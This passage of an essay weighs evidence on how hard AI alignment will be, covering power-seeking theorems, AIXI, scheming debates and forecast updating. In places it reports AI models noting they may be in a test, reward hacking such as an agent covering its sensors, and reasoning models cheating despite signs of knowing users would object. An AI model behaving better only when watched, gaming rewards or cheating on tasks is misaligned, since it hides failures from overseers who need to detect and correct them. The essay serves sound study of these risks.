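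A long stretch of intermediate AI capability helps with alignment only if developers can see the failures that occur during it and those failures resemble later ones. The evidence on visibility is mixed. Developers have found and reduced many kinds of misbehaviour, but in over half of the runs of one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output stated that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, developers will see fewer failures to correct.

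### How much should a failed forecast change?

Yudkowsky said in a 2023 interview that he must be wrong about something, and compared the situation to building a rocket for the first time, where a mistake is unlikely to make the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope objected that Yudkowsky's role in this comparison is that of an outside critic who says the rocket will fail, not the engineer. If the critic's reasons turn out to be wrong, the rocket is more likely to succeed. Pope noted that the remark makes sense if it was about the optimists' mistakes.

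The effect of a mistake depends on which other beliefs relied on it. Take the premise S that capable AI works like the formal ideal, with a fixed goal and explicit planning to achieve it. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose someone gives S a probability of 60%. They think formal theory would lead the way to general AI with a probability of 70% if S is true and 20% if it is false. Theory then fails to lead the way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of S falls to

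$$P(S \mid \text{failed forecast}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = 0.36$$

The table applies this change to four possible claims that alignment will be hard.

| How the claim relates to S | Probability if S is true | Probability if S is false | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends almost entirely on S | 90% | 10% | 58% | 39% |
| Depends partly on S | 80% | 50% | 68% | 61% |
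| Does not depend on S | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Is more likely if S is false | 50% | 70% | 58% | 63% |

The probability of S fell by 24 percentage points, so the probability of each claim changes by 24% of the gap between its first two columns. If there is no gap, the probability does not change. The calculation assumes that the failed forecast bears on alignment only through S.

Garfinkel's argument fits the same scheme. For people who rely on a forecaster's word, the shared premise is that the forecaster has good judgement. Suppose they think this is 50% likely, and expect good judges to get the route right 60% of the time and poor judges 20%. If the forecaster gets the route wrong, their confidence in the forecaster's judgement falls to 33%. But hardly anyone got the route right, and if good judges had only a 30% chance of doing so, confidence falls only to 47%. People who have checked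 the alignment argument themselves have less reason to change their minds.

One old worry was that developers would have to write human values into a machine as a formula, and would leave something out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more drug trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that advanced systems need not receive their goals in such a primitive form. The worry relied heavily on an outdated picture of how developers would specify goals, so it should count for much less in forecasts of alignment difficulty.

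The fear that a small team would suddenly produce an overwhelmingly powerful AI should lose weight too, because it assumed that insight mattered far more than compute. Garfinkel notes that classic presentations of AI risk often began with a sudden takeoff and built the rest of the argument on it. AI could still speed up its own development, but the largest training runs require large data centres. The claim that strong optimisation exploits flawed measures of success should keep its weight, because it never depended on how AI would be built. Concern about opacity should grow somewhat (see the last row of the table).

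### Trusting some results and testing the rest

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism of his counting argument. He considered experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming, but thought the theoretical arguments had received too little scrutiny and that more debate could bring quick progress. Turner wanted developers to keep testing pretrained models for scheming and to respond decisively if they observed a model seeking power on its own. He opposed writing laws as if such behavior were the likely outcome.

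People who study idealised agents defend them on different grounds. In the mid-2010s, a critic told researchers associated with Yudkowsky's institute that they were probably wasting time on AIXI, because real systems would contain nothing like Solomonoff induction. (The critic expected general AI to be a hodgepodge of special-purpose methods, which was also a poor guess.) One researcher answered that theorists could design a safe agent around an ideal predictor, then ask whether a practical method such as deep learning predicts well enough to replace it. Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard argued that AIXI's precision lets researchers discover hazards early, as Ring and Orseau did with tampering. Yudkowsky has since said that his institute used logic to state the obstacles clearly and never assumed that all AIs would be logical.

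Li and Teng's result about rare sources shows a weakness in the plan to replace the ideal predictor with a practical one. A safety proof for the ideal would not automatically cover a network with nearly the same average loss, and the situations that matter most for safety may well be rare. Theorists would need a proof that tolerates errors in rare situations, or a way to show that these errors do not occur where they would be dangerous.

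### When to trust a formal model

A formal model deserves more trust if its conclusion still holds under more realistic assumptions. Thorstad applies this standard to power-seeking by separating three claims: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue so much of it that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem mainly supports the first claim, but an argument for catastrophe needs the third.

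Thorstad's "Dreamland" example shows how much the theorem depends on how the options are described. In the earlier example, shutdown had nine alternatives, and avoiding it was best for 90% of random goals. Dreamland replaces shutdown with 91 harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different kinds of sheep, and one of these states is best for 91% of random goals. If real agents behaved this way, developers could make them safe by offering them enough harmless states. But counting outcomes is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour, in both examples, if a sensible agent would see the 91 states as much the same.

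The theorem also counts goals that an agent would have if its values were rearranged. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár made the assumption more realistic by considering only goals consistent with an agent's training rewards. Their result still depends on how training selects among those goals.

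AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a similar gap in informal arguments. Economic pressure and training may favour systems that are "goal-directed" in the sense that they complete tasks competently, but such systems need not have the drive to control everything that often follows from maximising a utility function.

Thorstad's positive case is weaker than his criticism. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But reasoning models have cheated while showing signs of knowing that users would object, so a refusal in conversation is limited evidence of what a model will do when it has a task to finish.

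A theory is also more trustworthy if its predictions came before the evidence. Omohundro made such predictions, as did Ring and Orseau, years before anyone could test language models for the behaviour they described. By contrast, Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models and have repeatedly claimed that their theory was compatible with new results. How much credit a theory gets should depend on what people would have expected without it. Engineers already knew from experience that programs exploit badly designed scores, so predicting reward hacking deserves little credit. Mazeika's finding that larger models have more consistent preferences was less obvious beforehand, so the theory of rational choice deserves more credit for it.

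The third standard is whether researchers can test the model on systems that exist. Jan Leike, who had studied AIXI's weaknesses with Hutter, was lead author of a 2017 paper that tested learning agents in tiny artificial worlds. In one, an agent earned reward for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. This was a small working version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

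One experiment supported part of the argument that alignment is hard and weakened another part. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignored the coin when they moved it, which confirmed that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. But moving the coin in about 2% of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Counting the goals that fit the training data gives no reason to expect such an easy fix.

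Some dangers might appear only in an AI that could succeed in taking over, so we can't test for them directly with present systems. People who predict such dangers can still name milder signs that should come first, and explain what it would mean if those signs failed to appear. Barnett and colleagues are right that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little of this. But Barnett and colleagues need to do the same for their own confidence in gradual correction, because nobody has yet tried it on a system capable of defeating its developers.

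### What is possible and what is likely

Mathematics is strongest when it proves that something is impossible. A system can behave well on any finite set of tests and still behave badly elsewhere, so tests alone can never guarantee that it is aligned. By an extension of Turing's argument, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever take some harmful action. These limits apply to deep learning as much as to AIXI, regardless of who was right about how general AI would be built.

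They also leave a lot of room for success. A developer only has to check the program they want to release, not every possible program, and can reject designs that are too hard to check. Statistical learning theory could not guarantee that large networks would classify new pictures well, but they did. To estimate how often a system that looks aligned will fail, researchers need evidence about which systems training produces.

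Legg's example of the two unmarked doors shows that an impossibility result can be correct but of little use for estimating the odds of failure. The agent in the example starts with no knowledge, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from human writing, some of it about which actions are dangerous. The theorem does not establish how often that knowledge will be enough to avoid the danger.
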